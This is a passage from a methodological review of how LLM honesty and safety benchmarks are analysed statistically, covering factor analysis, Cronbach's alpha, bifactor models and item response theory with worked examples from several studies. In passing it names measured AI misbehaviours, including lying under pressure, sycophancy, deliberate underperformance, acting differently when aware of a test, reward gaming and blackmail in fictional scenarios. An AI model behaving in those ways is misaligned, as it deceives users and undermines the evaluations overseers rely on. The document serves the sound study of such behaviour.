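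In *Cognitive Phantoms in LLMs Through the Lens of Latent Variables*, Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024) examined the latent structure of the scores that 365 people and three GPT models received on the HEXACO-60, a 60-item personality questionnaire. One of its six scales, Honesty-Humility, includes items about flattering people to get a promotion and stealing money if you would never be caught. They collected about 400 sets of answers from each model, varying the randomness of its output.

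In people, the items grouped roughly as the questionnaire's theory predicts, but in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 they didn't. The largest factor in both models consisted almost entirely of reverse-scored items, where agreeing counts against the trait. These items share a form of wording but no particular subject, so this looks like a method factor, which reflects how items are worded rather than a trait. A few Honesty-Humility items grouped together in GPT-4, but the full scale did not. The analysis was impossible for GPT-4 Turbo because it gave the same answer to some items every time.

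A researcher who looked only at total scores could have missed these problems. In people, Honesty-Humility correlated negatively with four dark personality traits, such as sadistic cruelty, at between −0.33 and −0.57. GPT-4's correlations were also negative, at about −0.23, which the researcher might have taken as evidence that the scale worked. GPT-3.5's were positive, at about 0.41, so its more "honest" answers tended to go with more "sadistic" ones.

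These results are weaker evidence about differences between models, because each row of data was another sample from the same model, with no change in its situation or training. A stable model might vary too little across samples for any factor to appear. Peereboom and colleagues acknowledge that treating one model as a population may be wrong. The study is good evidence against assuming that a human honesty scale keeps its meaning for language models, but it doesn't rule out a common factor in honesty tests designed for them.

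### Admitting ignorance in different situations

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026) measured behaviour directly. Their Epistemic Honesty Quotient uses 3,000 questions, with equal numbers about invented people and things, events after the model's training data ends, obscure facts, and documents from which they had removed the answer. They analysed 14 models.

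A program sorts each response into one of four groups: declining to answer, hedging, giving an unqualified correct answer, or giving an unqualified wrong one. If c is the share of unqualified correct answers and w the share of unqualified wrong ones, the first two sub-scores are

restraint = 1 − c − w

avoiding falsehood = 1 − w

The third, calibration, measures how closely a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy when it gives an unqualified answer. The overall score weights the three at 0.30, 0.45 and 0.25.

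Restraint and avoiding falsehood correlate at 0.99 because the two sub-scores differ only by c, the rate of correct unqualified answers, which is small in most of the data. The sub-scores are identical on questions about invented things and missing document values, where no unqualified answer can count as correct. The correlation therefore isn't evidence that two honesty traits go together. Calibration correlates with restraint at only 0.33 and with avoiding falsehood at 0.42, and both intervals include zero.

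Even these modest correlations depend heavily on one family of models. The four Claude models have the four highest overall scores. If we leave them out and recalculate the correlation between restraint and calibration from the published scores, it falls from 0.33 to −0.33. Ten models are too few to establish a negative relationship, but the change shows how little the data support a common factor linking the two.

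Models' overall scores on three of the four question types (invented things, recent events and obscure facts) correlate strongly with one another, at between 0.82 and 0.95. Scores on the fourth type, missing document values, are almost unrelated to the other three, with correlations between −0.21 and 0.02. For example, Amazon's Nova Pro ranked tenth on invented things but first on missing document values, while Claude 4 Sonnet ranked first on invented things and eleventh on missing document values.

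Şenol and colleagues suggest that recognising the limits of one's own knowledge may be a different skill from recognising what a document leaves out. All four types used the same scoring program and the same question about confidence, so a shared method can't be the whole explanation. But the last type may have been too easy. In a subset of documents that the researchers also tested with the answers restored, models declined or hedged 96.6 per cent of the time when the answer was missing. That is close to the maximum, and part of the remaining variation may come from the confidence models stated on a few wrong answers.

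The strong agreement among the other three also calls for some caution. Two people who labelled a sample of responses agreed closely (a kappa of 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), but the program's agreement with the final human labels was only 0.41. The program underestimated restraint by 14 percentage points on average, and by about 12 points less for Claude models than for the others. If the same error affects several types of question, it widens the gap between Claude and the other models on all of them, which may raise the correlations.

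### General capability as a rival explanation

Honesty tests could agree across methods and still measure general capability. A model with broader knowledge and better reasoning may score higher on all of them, even if models don't differ in any separate tendency to be honest. Researchers can check this with a partial correlation, which estimates how closely two tests agree among models of equal capability. If the tests correlate with each other at r, and with capability at a and b, the partial correlation is

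(r − ab) / √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

Suppose two honesty tests correlate at 0.64 with each other and each correlates at 0.80 with capability. Their partial correlation, controlling for capability, is zero, so capability explains all their agreement. A stronger correlation with capability leaves less of a test's variance to reflect anything else. At 0.95, only about 10 per cent is left, and much of that may be measurement error. Such a test can't show a separate honesty dimension, because high honesty and high capability would produce the same score.

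Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) applied this kind of check to safety benchmarks in *Safetywashing*. They standardised the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning, then used the weighted sum that captured the most variance, about 71 per cent, as a capability score. They then calculated the rank correlation between this score and each safety benchmark. Around half of the safety benchmarks correlated highly with capability, according to *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a summary of the study.

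Two tests of truthfulness correlated with capability in opposite directions. TruthfulQA correlated with it at 0.81, higher than the average correlation of 0.68 between two capability tests. Avoiding sycophancy correlated with it at −0.67, so more capable models tended to be more sycophantic. Because both figures come from the same models, TruthfulQA and avoiding sycophancy must have been negatively correlated with each other, at between −0.11 and −0.98. One factor therefore could not have raised both scores among chat models of that period.

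The choice of metric can also determine whether calibration looks distinct from capability or almost the same thing, even with the same models and questions. Ren and colleagues measured calibration in two ways. The calibration error, which compares stated confidence with actual accuracy, had a correlation of only 0.20 with accuracy. The Brier score, which averages the squared differences between a model's probabilities and the correct answers, had a correlation of 0.96. The Brier score also improves when a model is better at separating right answers from wrong ones, so a more accurate model can score better without being better calibrated.

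Later studies confirm that the link with capability varies from test to test. Desai and colleagues found that benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with each other, although the correlation with capability was negative for privacy and unsafe behaviour. In *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how readily models take harmful actions, the correlation between safety and users' ratings of general quality was only about 0.10.

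Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, show how unstable such correlations can be in small samples. One of their benchmarks asks models to judge whether recorded actions by AI agents were unsafe. The share of harmless records that a model correctly judged safe had a correlation of 0.85 with its score on a knowledge test across the first nine models, but 0.16 across 20. An apparent trade-off between this share and refusing harmful tasks also disappeared when the sample grew from seven models, where the correlation was −0.64, to 18, where it was 0.02. A quarter of the random seven-model groups drawn from those 18 had a correlation beyond ±0.5.

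The study also found a relationship that capability did not explain. Models that did less of the harmful work requested on one benchmark also resisted more attempts to trick them into answering forbidden requests. The correlation was 0.72 across 19 models after adjusting for scores on two knowledge tests. Honesty researchers need a similar result, in which tests of two different behaviours, preferably scored by different methods, still correlate among equally capable models.

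Adjusting honesty scores for capability has an effect only if the capability measure distinguishes between models. Şenol and colleagues tried to rule out capability as the cause of poor honesty scores by putting the missing answers back into their documents and asking the questions again. The models answered 99.2 per cent correctly, and GPT-5.4 mini got every question right despite ranking twelfth of 14 on epistemic honesty, so poor honesty scores didn't come from an inability to read a document. But because every model did almost equally well, the test can't show whether honesty is related to harder forms of reasoning.

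### Whether capability is part of honesty

One objection to all these adjustments is that honesty may require capability. A model can't reliably admit ignorance unless it can distinguish the questions it can answer from those it can't, and a model without stable beliefs has nothing consistent to be honest about. If so, removing everything that correlates with capability also removes part of honesty. Correlations across models can also mislead because newer models tend to be more capable and to have had more safety training.

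The objection is reasonable, but it supports only the narrower claim that capability may be necessary for some honest behaviour, not that it is enough. Suppose model A detects 90 per cent of the questions it can't answer and reports not knowing in half of those cases. Model B detects only half of the questions it can't answer but reports not knowing in 90 per cent of those cases. If neither model reports ignorance it hasn't detected, both report it on 45 per cent of the questions they can't answer. The usual score therefore makes them look equally honest, even though model A is better at detecting what it doesn't know and model B is more likely to report what it detects.

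Researchers can measure a model's candour separately from its ability to notice what it doesn't know. They could first estimate which questions the model knows it can't answer, for example from its confidence in a neutral setting, then score its candour only on those questions. MASK does something similar by comparing each answer with the model's own belief. If capability mainly limits what a model notices, candour scored this way should correlate less with capability than the original score does. Any remaining correlation could still reflect capability or better training, so researchers should report results with and without the adjustment.

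An overall honesty score could be useful even if honesty is not one latent variable. Desai and colleagues give the example of the Apgar score for newborn babies, which adds up five signs that don't need to correlate with one another. The total is useful because doctors want to know about all five signs, even if they have no single cause. Developers could build an honesty score the same way, weighting each failure by how much harm it does. Low correlations between the parts would then not undermine the score, but a high score would no longer be a reason to expect good results on an honesty test that it doesn't include.

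## Factor analysis of honesty scores across models

Once researchers have honesty tests they trust, they can use factor analysis to test claim (a), that one factor explains which models are more honest. Factor analysis checks whether a single latent variable could have produced the correlations between the tests. Several popular statistics, including the share of variance in the first component, can seem to support a single factor even when one could not have produced those correlations.

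### The one-factor model

The one-factor model describes a language model's score on test i as

xᵢ = λᵢF + eᵢ

F is the factor, such as a general level of honesty, λᵢ is the test's loading, and eᵢ is everything else that affects the score, including measurement error. If the scores and the factor are standardised, and the errors are unrelated to the factor and to one another, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings:

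rᵢⱼ = λᵢλⱼ

Under a one-factor model, two tests with loadings of 0.8 and 0.7 should correlate at 0.56, the product of their loadings. The one-factor model is testable because six loadings have to reproduce all 15 correlations among six tests.

Suppose researchers give many models three tests of lying under pressure and three of concealment. Tests of the same behaviour correlate at 0.6, and tests of different behaviours correlate at 0.2. All the correlations are positive, so models that do well on one test tend to do well on the others.

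One factor still can't explain these results. Tests 1 and 2 are pressure tests, and tests 4 and 5 are concealment tests. Under the one-factor model, r₁₂r₄₅ and r₁₄r₂₅ both equal λ₁λ₂λ₄λ₅. Here r₁₂r₄₅ is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, but r₁₄r₂₅ is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. If all six loadings are equal, the best fit is 0.6 each. That predicts a correlation of 0.36 for every pair, which is too low for tests of the same behaviour and too high for the rest.

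Replication Index's *A Tutorial on Hierarchical Factor Analysis* (2022) describes the same problem in data on people. In a study of intelligence, 14 measures all had strong positive correlations with one another, but a single general factor did not fit them.

### Eigenvalues and parallel analysis

Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of the tests that captures the most variance, then a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures the most of what remains, and so on. The variance of each sum is its eigenvalue. The eigenvalues of six standardised tests add up to six, so each sum's share of the total variance is its eigenvalue divided by six.

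In the example, the first component weights all six tests equally and has an eigenvalue of 1 + (2 × 0.6) + (3 × 0.2) = 2.8, which is 47 per cent of the variance. The second contrasts the pressure tests with the concealment tests and has an eigenvalue of 1 + (2 × 0.6) − (3 × 0.2) = 1.6, which is 27 per cent. The other four reflect differences between tests of the same behaviour, and each has an eigenvalue of 1 − 0.6 = 0.4.

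Researchers then must decide how many components reflect real factors. A common rule is to keep every component with an eigenvalue above 1, but chance correlations push some eigenvalues above 1 even when the tests are unrelated. John Horn proposed an alternative, parallel analysis, in 1965. As *Exploratory Graph Analysis for Factor Retention* explains, researchers simulate many tables of random numbers with the same number of rows and columns as the real one, and calculate the eigenvalues of each. They keep the first real component if its eigenvalue exceeds the average, or more strictly the 95th percentile, of the first eigenvalues from the random tables. They repeat the comparison for the second component and each one after it, and stop at the first that fails.

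With 100 models, random data rarely produce a second eigenvalue near 1.6, so parallel analysis would usually find both factors in the example. With about 20 models, the second eigenvalue from random data can approach 1.6, and the analysis could easily miss the concealment factor. If parallel analysis keeps only one factor in a small sample, that is therefore weak evidence that only one exists.

### Fit indices

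Fit indices measure how well a model with a given number of factors reproduces the correlations. Two common ones are the root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) and the comparative fit index (CFI):

RMSEA = √((χ² − d) / (d(n − 1)))

CFI = 1 − (χ² − d) / (χ₀² − d₀)

Here χ² measures the mismatch between the predicted and observed correlations, n is the number of language models tested, and d is the number of correlations minus the number of loadings needed to predict them. χ₀² and d₀ are the same quantities for a baseline in which all the tests are unrelated. An RMSEA of 0 and a CFI of 1 indicate a perfect fit. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) gives the usual cut-offs, under which a factor model is acceptable if its RMSEA is at most 0.10 and its CFI at least 0.90, and excellent if its RMSEA is at most 0.06 and its CFI at least 0.95.

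If we fit one factor to the six-test example and let the loadings vary, the RMSEA in a large sample is about 0.31 and the CFI about 0.59, so the model clearly fails. Two correlated factors fit perfectly. Real safety benchmarks can give similar results. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026), one factor explained 47 per cent of the variance across eight benchmarks but had an RMSEA of 0.32, and three factors fitted much better.

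### Cronbach's alpha

Researchers often report Cronbach's alpha as evidence that a set of tests measures one thing. Its standardised form, given in *Cronbach’s Alpha and Semantic Overlap Between Items*, depends only on the number of tests k and their average correlation r̄:

α = kr̄ / (1 + (k − 1)r̄)

The average correlation in the example is 0.36, so alpha is (6 × 0.36) / (1 + 5 × 0.36) = 0.77, which many researchers would consider acceptable for a single scale. But six tests that all correlated at 0.36 would have the same alpha and fit one factor perfectly. Sijtsma (2009) makes the general point in *On the Use, the Misuse, and the Very Limited Usefulness of Cronbach's Alpha* that alpha is unrelated to a test's internal structure.

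Alpha also rises with the number of tests, even when they measure several unrelated dimensions. Cortina (1993), in *What Is Coefficient Alpha?*, calculated it for hypothetical scales of this kind. With three independent dimensions, alpha is 0.28 for six items and 0.64 for 18, according to *Assessing behavioral and psychological symptoms of dementia*, which quotes the results.

### The bifactor model

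A bifactor model has one general factor that affects every test and a group factor for each cluster of tests. The factors are uncorrelated. *AI Cartography* (2026) presents a version for AI benchmarks, in which every question depends on a general ability and on a factor specific to its benchmark. In the honesty example, the model would have a general honesty factor, a pressure factor and a concealment factor.

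A pressure test and a concealment test share only the general factor, so their correlation of 0.2 must come from it. If the general factor affects all six tests equally, it accounts for 20 per cent of each test's variance. Tests of the same behaviour correlate at 0.6, so the group factor accounts for another 40 per cent. The remaining 40 per cent is specific to each test. The general factor therefore accounts for a third of the variance the tests share, 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.4). This proportion is called the explained common variance.

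Omega-hierarchical is the share of variance in the total score that comes from the general factor. The total score is the sum of six standardised tests, so its variance is the sum of all the entries in their correlation table, 16.8. The general factor contributes 36 × 0.2 = 7.2, so omega-hierarchical is 7.2 / 16.8 = 0.43. Adding the two group factors' contribution, which is also 7.2, gives a total omega of 0.86. The total score is thus fairly reliable, but half of its reliable variance is specific to pressure or concealment.

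The first component's 47 per cent is misleading because a principal component mixes every source of variance that points in the same direction. Of its 2.8 units of variance, 1.2 come from the general factor, 1.2 from the group factors and 0.4 from the individual tests. The general factor accounts for only 20 per cent of the total variance.

*Italian Adaptation and Psychometric Validation of the Cardiac Distress Inventory* uses a rule of thumb that a scale is essentially unidimensional if omega-hierarchical is at least 0.80 and explained common variance is at least 0.70. The six tests fall well short of both thresholds. These indices serve a slightly different purpose from RMSEA and CFI. Reise, Scheines and colleagues compared the two kinds of index as ways to decide whether multidimensional data are close enough to unidimensional for a one-factor model to be useful. With a very large sample,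 researchers can reject the hypothesis of exactly one factor even when the extra factors are too small to matter.

With only two groups of tests, the correlations alone cannot determine omega-hierarchical in a bifactor model. A general factor that affects pressure tests more strongly than concealment tests can reproduce exactly the same correlations, and omega-hierarchical could then be as high as 0.57. Researchers need at least three kinds of honesty behaviour, with several tests of each, to estimate it without assuming how strongly the general factor affects each group.

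### A general factor across 37 behaviours

*Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) provides the most direct evidence for a general factor that includes honesty. Petrova and Burden tested 24 models from nine developers on 904 scenarios covering 37 behaviours, eight of which they classed as honesty. Claude Opus 4.5 scored the responses from 1 to 5. In one sycophancy scenario, a user wants help polishing the finances of a subscription business that spends $150 to win each customer and gets back $60. If the model objects, the user mentions having raised $2 million for an earlier company and claims that a fellow founder approved the numbers.

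The first principal component explained 60.2 per cent of the variance, compared with 7.8 per cent for the second. Parallel analysis kept only the first component, which had an eigenvalue of 22.28 against a random threshold of 5.34. Alpha was 0.978. Petrova and Burden conclude that alignment, meaning how well models behave across all these areas, has a general factor like the one in intelligence tests. Squaring a behaviour's loading gives the share of its variance that the component explains. The honesty behaviours had these loadings on the first component.

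| Behaviour | Loading | Variance explained (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing to deceive | 0.955 | 91 |
| Resisting sycophancy | 0.885 | 78 |
| Giving truthful information | 0.873 | 76 |
| Staying truthful under pressure | 0.814 | 66 |
| Keeping consistent positions | 0.710 | 50 |
| Not lying by omission | 0.689 | 47 |
| Behaving well when aware of a test | 0.365 | 13 |
| Not underperforming on purpose | 0.232 | 5 |

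Resisting sycophancy and staying truthful under pressure both have high loadings, as claim (a) predicts. The two lowest loadings are hard to interpret because nearly every model scored close to the maximum on those behaviours.

However, this factor also covers behaviours other than honesty. Protecting users' privacy has a loading of 0.927, higher than that of giving truthful information, and not gaming reward signals has a loading of 0.859. If honesty tests correlate as strongly with privacy tests as with one another, the evidence supports a broad dimension of good behaviour rather than a separate one for honesty. Researchers would need a bifactor model with honesty as one of the groups to find out whether the honesty behaviours share anything beyond that broad dimension, and Petrova and Burden did not report one.

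They argue that several indicators converge on one factor: the mostly positive correlations, the high alpha, the first component's share and the parallel analysis. But most of these are the same fact in different forms. The average correlation between behaviours was 0.54, and with 37 behaviours the formula for alpha gives

α = (37 × 0.54) / (1 + 36 × 0.54) = 0.978

Alpha therefore gives no information beyond the average correlation. The size of the first component is nearly as predictable from that average. Its eigenvalue is at least 1 + 36 × 0.54 = 20.4, so the first component of any 37 measures with this average correlation explains at least 55 per cent of the variance, however many factors there are.

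The parallel analysis adds some independent information, mainly that the correlations aren't all due to chance. It is a weak test for a second factor when the first is this large. After the first component, only 14.7 of the 37 units of variance remain, compared with about 32 in random data. The second component is therefore compared with one from data that have more than twice as much variance left. It is smaller than that random component even though it holds about a fifth of the remaining variance in the real data.

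The small second component is better evidence for Petrova and Burden's conclusion. Suppose 36 measures formed two equal groups, with correlations of 0.75 within groups and 0.34 between them. Their average correlation would also be about 0.54 and their alpha about 0.98, but the second component would hold 21 per cent of the variance. In the real data it holds 7.8 per cent, which rules out such a clear split but not smaller group factors. The usual version of RMSEA and CFI can't be calculated because there are fewer models than behaviours, and Petrova and Burden acknowledge that the structure may not be stable.

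Narrow tests can produce an equally dominant factor. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026), the first eigenvalue was 7.4 times the second, close to Petrova and Burden's ratio of 7.7, but all the questions tested whether a model would refuse harmful requests. Petrova and Burden's result is more informative because they tested a much wider range of behaviours.

### An audit that found no factor

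The agent-safety audit by Wang and colleagues, which found that correlations between benchmarks were unstable in small samples, also included a principal component analysis of 18 models' results on two capability tests and three safety benchmarks. The safety benchmarks measured whether models recognise unsafe actions, resist malicious instructions hidden in the material they read, and avoid completing harmful tasks. When they ran the analysis on the models' ranks, parallel analysis kept no factors.

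Models often ranked differently on different safety benchmarks. Scores for resisting hidden instructions had a correlation of −0.33 with scores for avoiding harmful tasks. Llama 3.1 8B scored best of the 18 models at avoiding harmful tasks but worst at recognising harmless records, correctly identifying only 4 per cent of them as safe.

This isn't strong evidence that safety behaviours have no common factor. The first component explained 40.8 per cent of the variance, which for five measures is an eigenvalue of 2.04, just under the random threshold of 2.18. When Wang and colleagues used the original scores instead of ranks, it explained 48.7 per cent, an eigenvalue of 2.44, which is above the threshold. Five equally correlated measures need a correlation of about 0.3 to reach 2.18, so the analysis could easily have missed a weaker common factor. Wang and colleagues draw no conclusion about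 latent factors from it.

None of the three benchmarks measures honesty, so the audit doesn't directly contradict Petrova and Burden. The two studies also differed in method. Wang and colleagues used benchmarks from different research groups with different kinds of scoring, while Petrova and Burden built all their scenarios as one benchmark and had the same model judge every answer. Those shared methods could have raised Petrova and Burden's correlations, which would explain the contrast between the studies, but the choice of behaviours could also explain it.

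A small sample doesn't guarantee a single factor. Contreras's questionnaire study found five factors in 25 models' descriptions of themselves, and these remained almost unchanged when each model's repeated answers were averaged into one row.

### Why all the correlations might be positive

Capability tests have a strong general factor. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), one factor explained 75 per cent of the variance in ten benchmarks across 156 models. Scores on honesty tests that depend on capability will partly reflect that factor.

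Petrova and Burden found a correlation of 0.72 between their general factor and the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. They take this to mean that capability explains about 52 per cent of the variance in the factor. But they had capability scores for only 19 models, so the 95 per cent interval for the correlation runs from about 0.4 to 0.88, which corresponds to between 16 and 78 per cent of the variance.

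If capability affects each behaviour only through the general factor, we estimate that a typical correlation of 0.54 would fall to about 0.36 among equally capable models. That is still substantial, so capability probably doesn't fully explain the correlation. Alpha would fall only to 0.95, which is another reason not to rely on it.

On MASK, by contrast, larger models were no more honest. Those were older models, but a general honesty factor should produce similar results on both benchmarks for the same models.

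**Developer effort.** Some developers may work harder on every behaviour at once, as in World 1, the invented case in which effort alone made two behaviours correlate perfectly. Petrova and Burden acknowledge that their factor could be an artefact of developers using similar training for all their objectives. The overall scores fit this explanation, with the three Mistral models scoring lowest and Anthropic's three models all in the top four. Differences between developers account for about 85 per cent of the variance in the published scores, compared with about 35 per cent if we had assigned the models to developers at random. If scores on the individual behaviours cluster this strongly, the 24 models provide about as much information on the correlation between two behaviours as ten independent models would.

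Capability alone doesn't explain such differences. After adjusting for it, Wang and colleagues still found sizeable differences between developers in how often models resisted attempts to trick them into harmful answers, and smaller ones in how often they avoided blackmail and leaking information in fictional scenarios. Clustering can also distort a bifactor analysis. Strauss and Preacher warn that data from grouped subjects can appear to have a bifactor structure when the real cause is the grouping. One check is to subtract each developer's average from its models' scores and repeat the analysis. If the factor disappears, it reflects differences between developers.

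If the same judge gives every score, and its bias towards a model's general style accounts for 20 per cent of the variance in each, this method factor adds 0.2 to every correlation. Petrova and Burden found a correlation of 0.84 between their judge's scores and people's on 50 scenarios. On about 450 transcripts, the judge's scores correlated at 0.77 with GPT-5.2's and 0.72 with Gemini 3 Pro's. They also found that the judge had almost no bias towards other Claude models.

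These checks show that the judge can usually tell good responses from bad ones, but not whether it scores different behaviours independently. People and the judge rarely agreed on which failures a response contained (an F1 score of 0.11), even when they gave it similar marks. The judge's marks may partly reflect an overall impression, although Petrova and Burden suggest that unclear criteria or the rating interface may explain the disagreement. A better test would have different judges score different behaviours, then check whether the correlations between those behaviours fall.

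Shared method effects can appear in questionnaire answers as well as in judges' scores. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) found a dominant dimension in 50 models' answers to 45 questionnaires designed for humans. This dimension was substantially associated with social desirability, the tendency to give answers that make a good impression.

**Mutual reinforcement.** Behaviours can also correlate without any common cause, if improving one helps to improve another. Suppose two behaviours have independent causes a₁ and a₂, and each also gains a fraction c of the other's level:

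x₁ = a₁ + cx₂ and x₂ = a₂ + cx₁

If the two causes vary equally, the correlation between x₁ and x₂ is 2c / (1 + c²). When c = 0.3, the correlation is 0.55, about the average that Petrova and Burden found. Factor analysis would yield a strong general factor, but no single quantity would correspond to it.

Petrova and Burden suggest that training a model on one behaviour may improve others, but their data come from finished models and can't show whether it does. Researchers could test this by training copies of a model, each on a single behaviour. If only the trained behaviour improves in each copy, the behaviours probably don't reinforce each other, and developer effort becomes a more plausible explanation for the correlations.

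### Separating scale from ability

In an Oxford master's thesis, Kearns tried to separate the effect of model size from the abilities that researchers want to measure, using the scores of 4,395 open models on 19 reasoning and language tasks. The average rank correlation between tasks was 0.64. It fell to 0.48 after Kearns removed the part of each score that size predicted, so size explains some of the shared variation, but much of it remains.

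Kearns's structured capabilities model includes size directly. For a single ability, it would be

xᵢ = λᵢ(w log N + u) + eᵢ

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), w is how strongly the ability depends on size, and u is the part of the ability that size doesn't predict. Kearns used five abilities and fitted the model to transformed scores, because scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve as models grow, rising slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again near the maximum.

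In an ordinary factor analysis of the raw scores, one dominant factor explained 72 per cent of the common variance. In the structured model, the three largest factors explained 41, 36 and 14 per cent. Kearns concludes that the dominant factor was largely a proxy for size. But another version, which used the transformed scores and left out size, gave almost the same split (41, 37 and 14 per cent), so the transformation seems to have removed the dominant factor. Including size did improve the balance between fit and complexity on two standard criteria, although the RMSEA was slightly worse (0.068 compared with 0.062).

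This matters for honesty tests because many scores are now close to the maximum. The gap between 95 and 99 per cent honest answers may reflect a larger difference in the underlying tendency than the gap between 50 and 54 per cent, but ordinary factor analysis treats the two gaps as equal. Researchers should check whether a general honesty factor still appears after the same kind of transformation.

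Kearns's parallel analysis kept five factors in the raw scores, even though one was dominant. With thousands of models, the eigenvalues from random data are all close to 1, so even small factors pass the test. Petrova and Burden found one factor in 24 models and Kearns found five in 4,395, so the difference in their results is partly due to sample size. However, the models in Kearns's sample are less independent than they look. When Ilić and Gignac removed redundant models from an earlier set on the same leaderboard, 591 of 3,862 remained.

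For honesty, researchers could replace size with a capability score, since many developers don't publish the size of their models, and add a term for each developer. They could then test whether different honesty behaviours still correlate after accounting for capability and developer. Petrova and Burden's sample of 24 models is too small to test this well. Estimating nine developer averages and one capability effect leaves at most 14 independent differences for studying 37 behaviours.

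## Item response models and tests for a second dimension

Factor analysis of total test scores can't detect two dimensions inside one test. Two language models could each answer 60 of 100 questions honestly and get the same total, even if one flatters users on the remaining 40 and the other bluffs. Item response models avoid this problem by using each answer to each question, or item. They estimate how hard each item is and how sharply it separates language models, and place items and language models on the same scale.

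*Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) shows that reporting only a mean score assumes a single dimension. If the mean contains all the information in the answers about a model's ability, the test must measure only one ability, and every item must separate models equally sharply. No two items should then correlate negatively. If two do, either the test has more than one dimension or one of the items is faulty.

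### The two-parameter model

The most common item response model gives the probability that a model passes an item as

P = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here θ is the model's position on the latent variable, b is the item's difficulty and a is its discrimination, or how sharply it separates models with different values of θ. A model whose θ equals b has a 50 per cent chance of passing.

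Suppose a flattery item has a difficulty of 0.5 and a discrimination of 1.5. A model with θ = 1.5 answers honestly with probability σ(1.5 × 1) = 0.82, and a model with θ = −0.5 does so with probability σ(1.5 × −1) = 0.18. On an item with the same discrimination but a difficulty of −3, the two models answer honestly 99.9 and 97.7 per cent of the time. The gap between them is 64 points on the first item and two points on the second, although the difference in θ is the same. Item response models account for this, so they are useful when honesty scores are near the maximum. They still need some hard items, because an item's information about a model is a²P(1 − P), which approaches zero as P approaches 1. For the more honest model, the flattery item provides over 100 times as much information as the easy one.

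The Rasch model is a simpler version in which all items have the same discrimination. A three-parameter version adds a minimum chance of passing, for items that even weak language models sometimes get right.

With two latent variables, the formula becomes

P = σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + d)

where d reflects how easy the item is. If θ₁ is resistance to pressure and θ₂ is resistance to flattery, a pressure item might have discriminations of 1.5 and 0, and a flattery item 0 and 1.5. The two variables reduce to one if they correlate perfectly across models.

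### Local independence and leftover correlations

For any two items, local independence means that

P(x₁ and x₂ | θ) = P(x₁ | θ) × P(x₂ | θ)

If models with the same θ pass each of two items half the time, they should pass both 25 per cent of the time. If they pass both 40 per cent of the time, the items have a correlation of (0.40 − 0.25) / 0.25 = 0.6 that θ doesn't explain.

The usual measure of leftover correlation is Q3, which Yen introduced in 1984. Researchers subtract each predicted probability from the actual result (1 for a pass, 0 for a fail), then correlate these differences for two items across all the models. *Critical Values for Yen's Q3* (Christensen, Makransky and Horton, 2017) describes two reasons why Q3 might be high. The items may be linked, as when anyone who can walk several miles can also walk one, or a second dimension may affect a group of items. Two honesty items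 about the same fact would be linked, because a model that doesn't know the fact has no belief to contradict in either. Links like this usually affect isolated pairs or small clusters, while a second dimension raises correlations throughout a large group.

Researchers often flag any pair of items with a Q3 above 0.2, but Christensen and colleagues found cut-offs from 0.1 to 0.7 in use, with little evidence for any of them. In their simulations, the highest Q3 that arose by chance depended on the numbers of items and test-takers, so no single cut-off suits every study. Q3 is also slightly negative on average when local independence holds. Christensen and colleagues recommend simulating many data sets from the fitted one-dimensional model and comparing the observed Q3 values with the simulated ones, which is especially important in small samples. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026)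 leaves out both items in a pair when estimating the latent variable, but Q3 is still biased at a sample size of 48.

A cut-off of 0.2 can also miss a broad second dimension. Suppose half the items measure resistance to pressure and half measure resistance to flattery, all with a discrimination of 1.5, and the two tendencies correlate at only 0.5 across language models. A one-dimensional item response model would roughly capture their average. Among language models with the same average, we calculate leftover correlations of about 0.1 between items of the same kind and −0.1 between items of different kinds. None of these reaches 0.2, and their average is close to zero.

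This limits what we can conclude from the largest item-level analysis of TruthfulQA. In *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) fitted one dimension to the answers of 4,635 models. The average leftover correlation between items was 0.011, and 2.1 per cent of pairs exceeded 0.2, compared with 0.2 to 1.1 per cent on four other benchmarks. They conclude that local independence holds reasonably well, but the two-dimensional example would also produce an average near zero. They had also removed items that nearly every model passed and items that correlated below 0.1 with the total score, which left 627 of the original 817. Items that measure something other than the main dimension often correlate weakly with the total, so this step favours a one-dimensional result.

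### Essential unidimensionality

Few real tests satisfy local independence exactly. Stout (1989), in *A New Item Response Theory Modeling Approach with Applications to Unidimensionality Assessment*, proposed a weaker condition called essential unidimensionality, which requires one dominant dimension but allows minor ones. In practice, it requires that the average size of the leftover covariances,

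D(θ) = mean of |cov(xᵢ, xⱼ | θ)| over all pairs of items,

shrinks towards zero as researchers lengthen the test with more items of the same kinds.

One of Stout's examples is a reading test with five questions on each paragraph. Questions on the same paragraph have something in common besides reading ability, so a test with ten paragraphs has 11 dimensions on the strict definition. But only 8 per cent of the pairs of questions come from the same paragraph, and with 100 paragraphs the share falls to 0.8 per cent, so reading ability is the only dominant dimension. By contrast, a mathematics test in which every tenth item measures verbal ability is not essentially unidimensional, however long it is, because the verbal items always make up a tenth of it.

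If truthfulness is essentially unidimensional, a long test made up only of flattery items should rank models in the same order as a long test made up only of pressure items. A reliable total score doesn't establish unidimensionality, because Stout shows that a test made of two unrelated halves can still give a reliable total, which measures the sum of two abilities. He also stresses that dimensionality depends on the test-takers as well as the items. The same honesty items might have one dimension among older models and two among newer ones, if some developers have since trained specifically against flattery.

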